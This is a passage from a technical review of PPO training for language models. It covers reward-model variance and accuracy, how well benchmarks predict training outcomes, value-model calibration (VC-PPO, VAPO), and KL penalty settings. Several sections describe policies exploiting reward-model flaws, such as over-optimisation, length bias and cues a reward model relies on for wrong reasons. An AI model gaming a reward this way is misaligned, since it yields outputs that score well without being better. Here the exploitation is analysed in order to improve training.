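But real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, and some of the noise in that estimate does not shrink when the gaps do. Suppose the four narrow-gap scores were 5.03, 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00, and the value model predicted 5.10. The advantages would range from −0.07 to −0.10, so the update would push down all four responses by similar amounts. Such errors average out over many samples, but in any one batch they can outweigh differences this small. Multiplying the scores by 50 widens the gaps between neighbouring scores to 0.5, but a value model trained on the new scale with the same relative error would be off by about 4 to 5 points.

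The Adam optimiser also divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, which largely cancels a change in the scale of all the scores. In preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, scaling the rewards did not change the overall pattern of results. They suggest that scaling might help when combined with better gradient estimates, for example from more responses per prompt, or that developers could instead train reward models to leave wider gaps between scores.

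### Experiments with a known true reward

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on 8,284 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained it with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less compute than PPO. RLOO has no value model and compares each response with others to the same prompt.

They trained five reward models on preferences labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the starting policy rather than UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept every ranking correct. They put all the rewards on a common scale before training the policies.

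| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

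The 0% model would score highest of the five trained models on a benchmark built from UltraFeedback responses, although it was the worst at judging the policy's own responses.

The shrunken version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During roughly the first pass over the prompts, one of the trained reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. But in longer training with a trained reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as in other cases of over-optimisation. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

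After about half a pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including the shrunken one, which gave the policy almost nothing to learn from on half the prompts. That defect is more extreme than modestly small gaps on every prompt, although other shrinking factors and other shares of prompts gave similar results.

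The correlation between variance and the gain in true reward was weaker in other set-ups. It was 0.41 with a 1-billion-parameter policy and 0.39 with a different reward model as the true reward. It was 0.26 when the starting policy had been fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, but the five trained reward models had similar variances there, so variance could explain little.

Tests with four public reward models supported the claim that the best reward model depends on the policy being trained. For a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, training with a reward model that scored 74.5 on RewardBench raised the true reward by 0.32, compared with 0.28 for one that scored 90.9. For the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model, the higher-scoring reward model did better, raising the true reward by 0.124 compared with 0.097.

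High variance alone was not enough to produce a large gain in true reward. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four reward models, had the highest variance for every policy. When it was used to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the score it assigned rose by 0.58, the most for any reward model, but the true reward rose by only 0.09, the least.

### Two earlier observations

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues noticed that accuracy alone was not enough to judge a reward model. They trained their 7-billion-parameter reward models for 1,000 steps, about one pass over the data. The models were about as accurate after 200 steps as at the end, yet PPO gave unsatisfactory results when they started it from the 200-step model.

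Small gaps between reward scores might explain the poor results. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing scores apart even after the reward model ranks the responses correctly, so a reward model stopped early in training probably gives responses closer scores. But Zheng and colleagues also initialised the value model with the reward model's weights, so a worse value model could equally explain the results.

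In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three T5 models, the largest with about 770 million parameters, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, and their accuracy depended on how much they were trained.

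| Quality scored | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the reward model used as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The main weakness of this experiment is that the judges were barely more accurate than the best reward models under test, so the results may partly reflect the judges' own errors. Each task also had only one most accurate reward model and many less accurate ones. If the results were noisy, one of the less accurate models would often rank first by chance alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that high accuracy does harm, though it is consistent with the weaker claim that accuracy alone does not determine which reward model works best.

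### Do benchmarks predict the results of training?

Accuracy should predict how well a reward model works for best-of-$n$ sampling, because the method uses only the order of the scores. If a reward model ranks every pair correctly, it always selects the best of the $n$ responses, even when their scores are very close. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by using each to select one of 16 responses per prompt. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses.

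Their PPO results were very different. They ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from an open 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, with training prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
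| Built on Tülu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the very bad reward models, but among the nine well-matched reward models, scores above about 50 brought no further gain. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best for best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with it only raised the policy's score from 54.1 to 54.5. Across the 14 reward models that scored at least 49.8, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result was −0.72, mainly because the mismatched reward models scored well on the benchmark and did poorly in PPO. RM-Bench and the original RewardBench showed the same pattern.

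Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to reward models that came from a different model family than the policy or were trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Such a reward model might give the policy's responses scores that vary too little, or it might score them less accurately. The PPO averages come from the best checkpoint across several settings, so they do not show how often runs failed. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

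Low variance can explain slow progress, but not a policy that gets worse while its reward rises. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) observed such a decline in *R-Align* with a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with each of two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had pairwise accuracies of 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved from an average of 53.9 to 59.1 on eight tests, but the performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

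On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the reward model RRM-32B reached 59% of its correct verdicts for a wrong reason, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a reward model might prefer a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. As with length, a policy can exploit such a cue without writing better replies, even if the cue predicts the right answer on a fixed test.

Lai and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy on three benchmarks correlated only weakly (0.22 to 0.38) with the policy's average performance after training. A stricter score that also required the right reason correlated much more strongly (0.92 to 0.96). The stricter score is promising, but the comparison included only a few reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to do well on it. The models' accuracies on HelpSteer3 also differed by only about three points, which made it hard for accuracy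 to predict performance.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge responses by an individual user's preferences, but it only weakly predicts training results. Its ranking of reward models had a rank correlation of 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks. Its correlation with best-of-$n$ results was 0.26, far below RewardBench 2's, so a benchmark's predictive value depends on the task even for best-of-$n$.

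## How does the value model add to the instability?

The reward model gives each response a single score, which does not show which tokens contributed to it or whether it is high for that prompt. PPO therefore also needs predictions from the value model, a second learned model that is trained on the reward model's scores.

Errors in the reward model carry over to the value model because the value model trains on the reward model's scores. They often carry over through the starting weights too, since many developers, including Zheng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, copy the reward model's weights into the value model at the start of PPO.

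The harm from a wrong value prediction depends on the GAE parameter $\lambda$. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that value estimates act as a baseline and so do not change what training maximises on average, which is exactly true only at $\lambda = 1$. When $\lambda$ is below 1 (it is usually 0.95), predictions at later tokens partly replace the actual reward, so errors in them can push the policy steadily in a wrong direction.

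### Low predictions for unfinished text

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied how PPO fails when a model writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. A program checked each final answer and gave a reward of 1 or −1. They used no KL penalty. A learned reward model affected training only through the value model's starting weights, so errors in a learned reward cannot explain the failure.

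With ordinary PPO, accuracy fell as soon as training began, and responses became much shorter. Nothing in the answer checker favoured short responses, so Yuan and colleagues looked at the advantages and found that earlier tokens received larger positive ones.

They trace this pattern to the reward model, whose training constrains only the score at the end of a complete response. In practice, its outputs at earlier tokens are low. In an example that Huang and colleagues had logged in 2024, the reward model's output for one summary was −4.87 at the first token, −7.04 at the fifth and 0.65 at the end marker. Outputs before the end marker were almost always negative, for every policy and reward model they examined. A good value model would predict roughly the expected final score at every token.

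A value model that starts from a reward model's weights predicts a poor outcome for any unfinished response, and its predictions rise as the text nears its end. GAE counts each rise as a positive prediction error, and its sums for earlier tokens include more of these errors.

An example shows why this can shorten responses. Suppose every response earns a reward of 1, whatever its length. If the value model correctly predicted 1 throughout, every advantage would be 0. Suppose it instead predicts 0 at the start and 0.01 more after each token, reaching 1 after 100 tokens. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token then gets an advantage of 0.20, and a token ten places from the end gets 0.08. Yuan and colleagues observed this pattern of larger advantages for earlier tokens.

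Halfway through the response, the value model predicts 0.50. If the policy ends the response there, the end marker gets an advantage of $1 - 0.50 = 0.50$. If the policy writes the other 50 tokens, the next token gets an advantage of only 0.18, because GAE gives less weight to the later rises in the prediction. The update therefore favours stopping, even though both choices earn the same reward. With $\lambda = 1$, both advantages would be 0.50 and the update would favour neither choice.

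### How the final reward fades

The second fault is in the value model's training target, which in standard PPO is the advantage at each token plus the model's previous prediction for that token. As in the advantage, the final reward counts for less at tokens further from the end. With $\lambda = 0.95$, its weight is 7.7% at 50 tokens from the end and 0.6% at 100. The rest of the target comes from the value model's own predictions at later tokens, so the model is slow to correct predictions that start out too low.

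If the value model fitted its targets exactly, information about the reward would spread backwards by about $1/(1-\lambda) = 20$ tokens per round of training. It would cross a 53-token summary in about three rounds but need about 400 to cross an 8,000-token solution. These figures are rough because real networks generalise between positions, but they suggest why a setting of $\lambda$ that works for summaries can fail for long reasoning.

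### Two repairs

Yuan and colleagues call their corrected method value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. It first pretrains the value model to predict the actual rewards of responses generated by a fixed policy. The policy starts to change only after this pretraining.

VC-PPO also uses a separate $\lambda$ for each network. The value model trains with $\lambda = 1$, so its target at every token is the actual reward. The policy uses a lower $\lambda$, which limits the noise in its advantages.

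The main result is a rise in AIME accuracy from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the two runs had different limits on text length.

| Method | 8,000-token limit | 16,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | not reported |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 48.8% |

At the shorter limit, the two repairs together added 36 points. After pretraining, responses no longer collapsed in length, though more pretraining was not always better. Measured after 100 steps of training, 50 steps of pretraining gave 20.6%, 100 steps gave 30.1% and 150 steps gave 25.1%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that 150 steps led to overfitting.

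The evidence for separate $\lambda$ values is harder to interpret. With the value model's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, accuracy was 41.3% for a policy $\lambda$ of 0.95, 41.9% for 0.99 and 29.4% for 1. The run listed as VC-PPO without separate values also scored 29.4% and matches the run with a policy $\lambda$ of 1 on three of four measures, so it probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. If so, it shows that noisy advantages hurt the policy but doesn't test whether fading rewards harm the value model.

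A follow-up, *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), provides a clearer test. It combines both repairs with five other changes and removes each of the seven in turn, again using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, tested on AIME 2024.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11% |
| VAPO without separate $\lambda$ values | 33% |
| VAPO without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45% |
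| Full VAPO | 60% |

Removing any of the other four changes lowered the score by 5 to 14 points. Pretraining the value model mattered most, and without it the run collapsed much as ordinary PPO did. Three runs of the full method peaked at 60% to 61%, and none crashed.

The length-adaptive version sets the policy's $\lambda$ according to the length $l$ of each response:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

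This gives 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. For long responses, the value model's prediction error at the final token reaches the first token with a weight of only about $e^{-1/\alpha} = e^{-20}$, or two billionths. The training signal for early tokens must therefore come almost entirely from changes in the value model's predictions. That can work only if those predictions are good, which may be why removing the pretraining did so much damage.

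### Does the starting point matter?

Two earlier studies seem to disagree with these results. In dialogue experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues started the value model either from the reward model or from the supervised fine-tuned model with a new output layer. The runs differed early on but converged to similar results. Huang and colleagues favoured starting from the reward model, citing earlier work in which this improved the first policy updates and reduced drift.

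The two groups disagree less than they appear to. Zheng and colleagues also warned that scoring a whole response is a different task from predicting its outcome at every token. They found that pretraining the value model made PPO more stable, and they recommended it. Huang and colleagues did not compare their choice with a pretrained value model. The remaining dispute is whether a poor starting point for the value model disrupts only early training or causes a lasting collapse.

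Response length is a plausible explanation. In Huang and colleagues' short summaries, the final reward had a weight of about 7% even in the first token's target, so the value model could correct its early predictions within a few rounds. When solutions are thousands of tokens long, the policy may stop writing out its reasoning before the value model improves. It then rarely produces the long, correct solutions from which it could learn to reason again.

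However, the experiments also differed in other ways. Both earlier studies used a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves while the value model improves, and Yuan and colleagues used none. Zheng and colleagues also normalised and clipped the rewards. None of these studies varied response length alone, so length is still the most likely explanation, but it is unproven.

Training can go wrong at the start even without a reward model. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a randomly initialised value model made the policy collapse immediately. A warm-up phase prevented the collapse, and so did an initial bias of 0.1 with no random variation in the starting weights. A value model initialised this way makes the same prediction for every token, which gives no information about the text but avoids spurious changes in predicted value from one token to the next.

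More recent work often leaves the reward model out. *Le Critique* (2026) started its value model from a copy of the policy with a random output layer and pretrained it for only 20 steps. Even so, the value model could be a better baseline than a simple average of rewards when it received useful information that the policy did not see.

### Problems that remain after the repairs

Training the value model with $\lambda = 1$ has a cost. Every token in a response gets the same target $R$, the final reward. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, split the resulting loss for a response of $T$ tokens into two parts:

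$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2,$$

where $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ is their average. The second part penalises any variation in the predictions within a response. To find out how much the predictions ought to vary, Li and colleagues sampled many continuations from intermediate points and measured how often each point led to a correct answer. These success rates sometimes changed sharply within a few steps, while the value model's predictions stayed nearly flat.

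With unlimited data, the best predictions would still follow the true success rates, because the same kind of partial solution would appear with many different outcomes. The flattening therefore comes from limited training. Li and colleagues reduced it by training the value model on only three well-separated tokens per response. In a 4-billion-parameter model, this cut the prediction error by 36% when measured 30% of the way through a response, and by 21% when measured 90% of the way through.

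Noise in the rewards is another difficulty. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, calculate the average squared size of the gradient in the value model's last layer for a text $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla \mathcal{L}_V\|^2 \mid s\big] = \|h(s)\|^2\Big[\big(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(R \mid s)\Big],$$

where $h(s)$ contains the features that feed into that layer. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the predictions improve, but the second does not. For example, if a policy solves a problem half the time for a reward of 1 or 0, the variance is 0.25. A prediction that is off by 0.1 contributes only 0.01. The noise does not change the best prediction, but in a finite batch the prompts with the most variable rewards can dominate the update. Random reward noise adds to this variance, so it can disturb the value model even where it averages out of the policy's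 gradient.

Zhou and colleagues also found that excluding responses that hit the length limit can backfire. Developers often do this because the reward for an unfinished answer is unreliable. If they exclude these responses from the value model's training too, the value model learns the average reward of finished responses only. The policy's finished responses can then improve while it finishes fewer responses overall. In one coding run, the share of unfinished responses approached 100%.

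Their remedy keeps unfinished responses in the value model's training, gives less weight to prompts with variable rewards, and uses smaller batches for the value model. In their comparison on coding, mathematics and search tasks, only this method stayed stable on all three. Ordinary PPO and VAPO did not, although every method began with 30 steps of value pretraining. The comparison used one run per method and task and left out one part of VAPO, so it does not rank the methods reliably, but it does show that pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a stable run.

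Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, have since trained value models for policies with up to 397 billion parameters. They found that responses from the starting policy include too few long, correct solutions, so they pretrained the value model on responses from policies of different strengths. The value model's new output layer also produced much larger gradients than the rest of the network. Limiting the total gradient therefore shrank the useful updates to the other layers too, so they raised the limit from 1 to 10.

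One method uses $\lambda = 1$ for the value model and a length-adaptive $\lambda$ with $\alpha = 1.5$ for the policy. In a long response, the first token's advantage then includes the final token's temporal-difference error at a weight of about 51%. With a 397-billion-parameter policy, this method averaged 87.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 85.1% for a modern version of GRPO.

### Can a better value model absorb reward errors?

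*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make the value model less sensitive to wrong rewards. It forces the value model to compress its representation of the text, keeping mainly what helps predict the reward. It also adds losses based on a frozen language model's output layer, which are meant to keep the value model focused on meaningful words.

Their main test with a learned reward model used 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and real customer-service dialogues. GPT-4o talked with each policy and graded it against a fixed scoring guide. Before reinforcement learning, the policy averaged 85.9% on three measures of completion.

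| Method | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 88.2% | 81.4% | 52.4% | 40.1% |
| PPO with an improved reward model | 85.5% | 81.0% | 55.5% | 47.7% |
| GRPO | 83.6% | 48.1% | 39.1% | 36.2% |
| VRPO | 88.1% | 88.1% | 85.3% | 83.8% |

GRPO collapsed even though it uses no value model, so a bad value model cannot be the only cause. Responses grew much longer under both PPO and GRPO, whereas Yuan and colleagues saw responses get shorter with a rule-based reward. Zhu and colleagues attribute the growth to a reward model that overrates long responses. The average length hardly changed under VRPO.

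A value model can average out random reward noise because it learns from many responses, but it does not average out systematic reward error, because predicting high rewards for overrated responses is correct. At $\lambda = 1$, even a perfect value model would leave the average push towards those responses unchanged. At a lower $\lambda$, a value model that has not learned the reward model's bias towards long responses could pass less of the error on to early tokens. This may be how VRPO works, but Zhu and colleagues do not test it by varying $\lambda$.

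In a smaller test on mathematics, the rewards came from majority votes among a model's own answers, which are often wrong. VRPO averaged 42.4% on four benchmarks, compared with 39.5% for PPO. The average was 38.5% with only the compression and 39.3% with only the language-based losses, so neither addition beat PPO by itself. Four random seeds gave nearly identical results in another mathematics experiment, but Zhu and colleagues report no such check for the dialogues. In the dialogue test, VRPO avoided the collapse but finished about two points below the policy it started from.

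## Which settings decide whether a run succeeds?

Developers choose more than the GAE parameter $\lambda$ and the value model's starting weights before a PPO run. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists 12 or more interacting choices in PPO with a learned reward and rates this pipeline as needing the most tuning of the standard ones. Testing every combination of three values for each of 12 settings would take 531,441 runs. Huang and colleagues wrote in a 2023 blog post that one run of OpenAI's 2019 summarisation code took almost four days on a machine that rented for $31.21 an hour, or about $3,000. Developers therefore test a few settings and copy the rest from earlier work.

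### A complete configuration

The table shows the settings that Huang and colleagues used in 2024 to train summarisers of Reddit posts.

| Stage | Setting | Value | Needed only for a learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Passes over the comparisons | 1 | Yes |
| | Learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | Yes |
| | Comparisons per batch | 64 | Yes |
| Reward processing | Shift of all scores | Human-written summaries average 0 | Yes |
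| | KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.05 | Mostly |
| | Score for a response with no end marker | −1 | Mostly |
| | Reward whitening | Tried with and without | No |
| PPO | Learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-6}$, falling steadily | No |
| | Responses in the whole run | 1,000,000 | No |
| | Responses per batch | 512 | No |
| | Passes over each batch | 4 | No |
| | Clip range $\epsilon$ | 0.2 | No |
| | Sampling temperature | 0.7 | No |
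| | Maximum response length | 53 tokens | No |
| | Dropout | Off | No |
| Value model | Starting weights | Copied from the reward model | No |
| | $\lambda$ | 0.95 | No |
| | Weight of the value loss | 0.1 | No |
| | Clip range for predictions | 0.2 | No |

Six of these 19 settings exist wholly or mostly because the reward comes from a trained network. A rule that checks final answers needs no training and can count an unfinished response as wrong. It also stays accurate when the policy moves away from the reference policy, which removes one of the main reasons for a KL penalty. Yuan and colleagues trained with such a rule and no KL penalty. The other 13 remain whatever the source of the reward.

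### The scale of the scores changes the KL penalty

Settings from different stages can have the same effect. If a developer multiplies every score by $c$, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[c\,r] - \beta\,\text{KL} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\text{KL}\right).$$

Multiplying the reward model's scores by a positive constant $c$ has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL coefficient $\beta$ by $c$, because $c\,r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = c\,(r - (\beta/c)\,\mathrm{KL})$ and the factor $c$ in front does not change which policy is best. A developer can therefore weaken the KL penalty by accident, for example by training the reward model for longer, because the Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing scores apart.

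Huang and colleagues trained reward models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, whose scores had standard deviations of 1.36 and 1.91. They used $\beta = 0.05$ with both, so the KL penalty was about 1.4 times weaker for the larger model, relative to the spread of its scores. A $\beta$ of 0.07 for the larger model would have offset this. The comparison is rough because the standard deviations cover the whole validation set and include differences in average score between prompts, which do not affect the optimum.

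Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs over-optimised, but none of the larger runs did. A relatively weak penalty doesn't explain this, because the 1-billion-parameter runs' reward model had a standard deviation of 1.66, which made its penalty relatively stronger than the 6.9-billion-parameter model's.

OpenAI's 2019 code had two features that kept the scale under control. It shifted and stretched the reward model's scores so that responses from the pretrained model had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The 2020 summarisation work and the 2024 reproduction kept only the shift. The older code also adjusted $\beta$ during training. For its text-style tasks, it started at 0.15 and, after each batch of $n$ responses, applied

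$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left[1 + \frac{n}{10{,}000}\,\text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}}{6} - 1,\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\right].$$

$\beta$ rises when the policy is more than 6 nats from the reference policy and falls when it is closer. With 512 responses per batch, $\beta$ changes by at most 1% per update. This rule makes the scale of the scores matter much less, but the developer has to choose a target KL divergence instead of a value for $\beta$.

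The equivalence between $c$ and $\beta$ applies only to the optimum of the objective. Some other settings that affect a run, such as the clip on the value model, are in units of reward and do not scale with the scores. The clip removes any benefit from moving a prediction more than 0.2 in one round, so correcting a prediction that is 4 points too low takes about 20 rounds. If the scores were ten times larger, the same error would be 40 points and take about 200 rounds to correct.

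### Comparing ways to steady PPO

Zheng and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of these settings in 2023, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model.

| Method | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward scaling | Divides rewards by a running standard deviation | Much the same as plain PPO |
| Reward normalisation and clipping | Also subtracts the mean and cuts off values beyond $\pm\delta$ | Stable for a limited time |
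| Advantage normalisation and clipping | Does the same to advantages | Similar to reward clipping but harder to tune |
| Entropy bonus | Rewards the policy for staying uncertain about the next token | Stable only with exact tuning |
| KL penalty, weight 0.05 | Deducts reward for moving away from the reference policy | Lasting stability |
| Different PPO clip ranges | Change the limit on each update | Little effect |
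| Gradient clipping | Limits the total size of each gradient | No clear difference |

Reward clipping can be severe. At $\delta = 0.3$, one of the values Zheng and colleagues tried, about three-quarters of normally distributed scores would fall outside the limits. Most responses would then receive a reward of exactly 0.3 or −0.3, and no response could gain more than 0.6 over another, however badly the reward model overrated it. Even so, the reward and the KL divergence kept climbing at this setting, and the researchers inferred that the policy would still collapse in a longer run. Looser limits led to higher rewards late in training, but higher rewards did not mean better responses, so they could not use the reward to choose a limit.

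The entropy bonus was the most fragile method. The program has to cap the bonus, because otherwise the policy can keep raising its reward by becoming more random. When Zheng and colleagues changed the cap by only 10%, the run failed. Even with a cap that worked, they found no clear advantage of the bonus over the KL penalty.

Adding more safeguards did not always help. Modifying the advantages conflicted with clipping the value loss. Training converged with two combinations, one using reward scaling and value clipping and the other using normalisation and clipping of both rewards and advantages. Zheng and colleagues advise against mixing these methods freely.

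They combined the choices that worked best into a recipe called PPO-max:

- normalise and clip the rewards using a running mean and standard deviation, and then deduct the KL penalty;
- start the value model from the reward model and pretrain it before PPO begins;
- clip the value loss and the total gradient;
- keep only a small store of sampled responses to train on;
- add a loss for predicting ordinary pretraining text, to preserve the model's other abilities.

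PPO-max trained steadily for 10,000 steps. On English prompts that tested harmlessness, human evaluators preferred its responses 62% of the time and the supervised fine-tuned model's 5% of the time. On prompts that tested helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%. PPO-max also needed a good starting policy. When Zheng and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, the policy's command of language deteriorated badly.

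These evaluations compare PPO-max with a model that had no reinforcement learning, so they do not show how much each part of the recipe contributes. The comparisons between methods rely mainly on training curves, often from runs that used a subset of the data and stopped early. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed for stability more than for the best final performance.

Zheng and colleagues recommend controlling fluctuations in the rewards, but Kutalev and Markoff had more success normalising advantages. This may be partly because Kutalev and Markoff used small adapters instead of full networks. Their method eventually degraded the policy, so they tracked scores on standard tests such as GSM8K and MMLU during training to catch any decline.

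### How small can the KL penalty be?

Zheng and colleagues considered the KL penalty critical to stability. They report that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave it a weight of 0.001 in 2022 and saw no significant effect on training. The two findings are compatible because a weight of 0.001 is close to no penalty. At that weight, a policy 50 nats from the reference policy loses only 0.05 points of reward, compared with 2.5 points at a weight of 0.05. The result at 0.001 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a penalty 50 times larger.

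The two groups still disagree about whether PPO needs a substantial penalty, since Bai and colleagues trained useful models almost without one. One difference is that they updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human comparisons, which can correct some of the errors that a policy would otherwise exploit.

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found that reducing the penalty below a certain point was counterproductive. They used PPO to train a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and searched over the learning rate, $\beta$, the batch size and the number of passes over each batch. A learning rate of $10^{-6}$, two passes and 512 responses per batch worked best. Training was unstable with batches of either 128 or 2,048 responses.

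In theory, a smaller $\beta$ should always allow a higher reward, and lowering it from 0.3 to 0.05 did so. Below 0.05, the policy collapsed before reaching its highest possible reward and ended up worse than the policy trained at 0.05. Lin and colleagues observed this pattern across more than 20 runs. The reward dropped suddenly in these failures, which shows that the optimisation broke down. This differs from over-optimisation in which the reward curve still looks normal.

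The value model seems to have been involved in the collapses. In several runs, its loss rose sharply before the collapse or at the same time. Raising, lowering or repeatedly changing its learning rate made no clear difference. Lin and colleagues got better results by restarting from the policy three rounds before the failure with a new value model, and training only the value model for the first round. Training still tended to collapse 10 to 20 rounds later, but by then the reward was much higher. The collapses may happen because a weak penalty lets the policy change faster than the value model can follow, though they did not test this directly.

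The threshold of 0.05 belongs to one model, one reward model and one set of other choices. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs failed at exactly 0.05, and Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments with no penalty. Recent values still vary widely:

- *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses a fixed weight of 0.001 in PPO with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model.
- *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) uses 0.2, with REINFORCE and a value model instead of PPO.

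These values differ by a factor of 200, but we can't compare them directly without knowing the spread of the scores. Run length and learning rate matter too. The 2026 PPO runs used about 108,000 responses, roughly a ninth of Huang and colleagues' total, and a third of their peak learning rate. A short run with small steps limits how far the policy can move, even if the penalty barely restricts it.

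### Implementation details that change the result

Some choices, such as how to score a summary without an end marker, are easy to overlook because they look like programming details. Huang and colleagues gave any such summary a fixed score of −1, which encourages the policy to finish within the length limit.

Giving unfinished responses a fixed score, such as −1, works only if finished responses usually score higher. For one Reddit post, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −3.4 to a summary by a supervised fine-tuned model and 2.9 to one by a policy trained with PPO. When finished responses score around −3.4, a score of −1 rewards the policy for not finishing. Shifting all scores so that human-written summaries average zero reduces this risk but cannot remove it for every prompt, because typical scores vary between prompts.

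Many developers use the end marker as the padding token, which can prevent the policy from learning to stop. Programs add padding tokens to bring short texts up to a standard length, and they ignore those tokens in training. If the end marker is also the padding token, supervised fine-tuning ignores it too, and the model then often continues writing until it reaches the length limit. If every response earned −1 for this reason, PPO would have no differences in reward to learn from. Huang and colleagues therefore used a separate padding token.

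Whitening is another detail with side effects. It normalises the numbers in a batch by subtracting their mean $m$ and dividing by their standard deviation $s$. OpenAI's 2019 code did this to the advantages, and also to the reward at each token, but there it added the mean back afterwards:

$$R'_t = \frac{R_t - m}{s} + m.$$

Huang and colleagues trained policies with and without reward whitening. The policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries that won fewer comparisons, but the two kinds of policy did about equally well on summaries of the same length.

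The formula may explain the shorter summaries. If every summary has 30 tokens and a score of 2, then without the KL penalty the mean reward per token is 0.067 and the standard deviation is 0.36. After whitening, the last token's reward is 5.45, while every other token's reward falls from 0 to −0.12. Each extra token therefore lowers the total reward by the equivalent of about 0.04 points of the original score. If the average score were negative, each extra token would add a small bonus instead.

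The order of normalising the score and subtracting the KL penalty also matters. The 2019 code subtracted the penalty before whitening, so whitening scaled the score and the penalty by the same factor. PPO-max normalises the score first and then subtracts the penalty. Dividing the score by $s$ has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying $\beta$ by $s$, so the penalty becomes stronger if the scores spread out during training.

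Leaving dropout on can also distort an update. A token might have a probability of 0.10 in one forward pass and 0.13 in the next, giving a ratio of 1.3. That ratio would be outside the clip range even though the policy had not changed. The same noise would enter the KL penalty.

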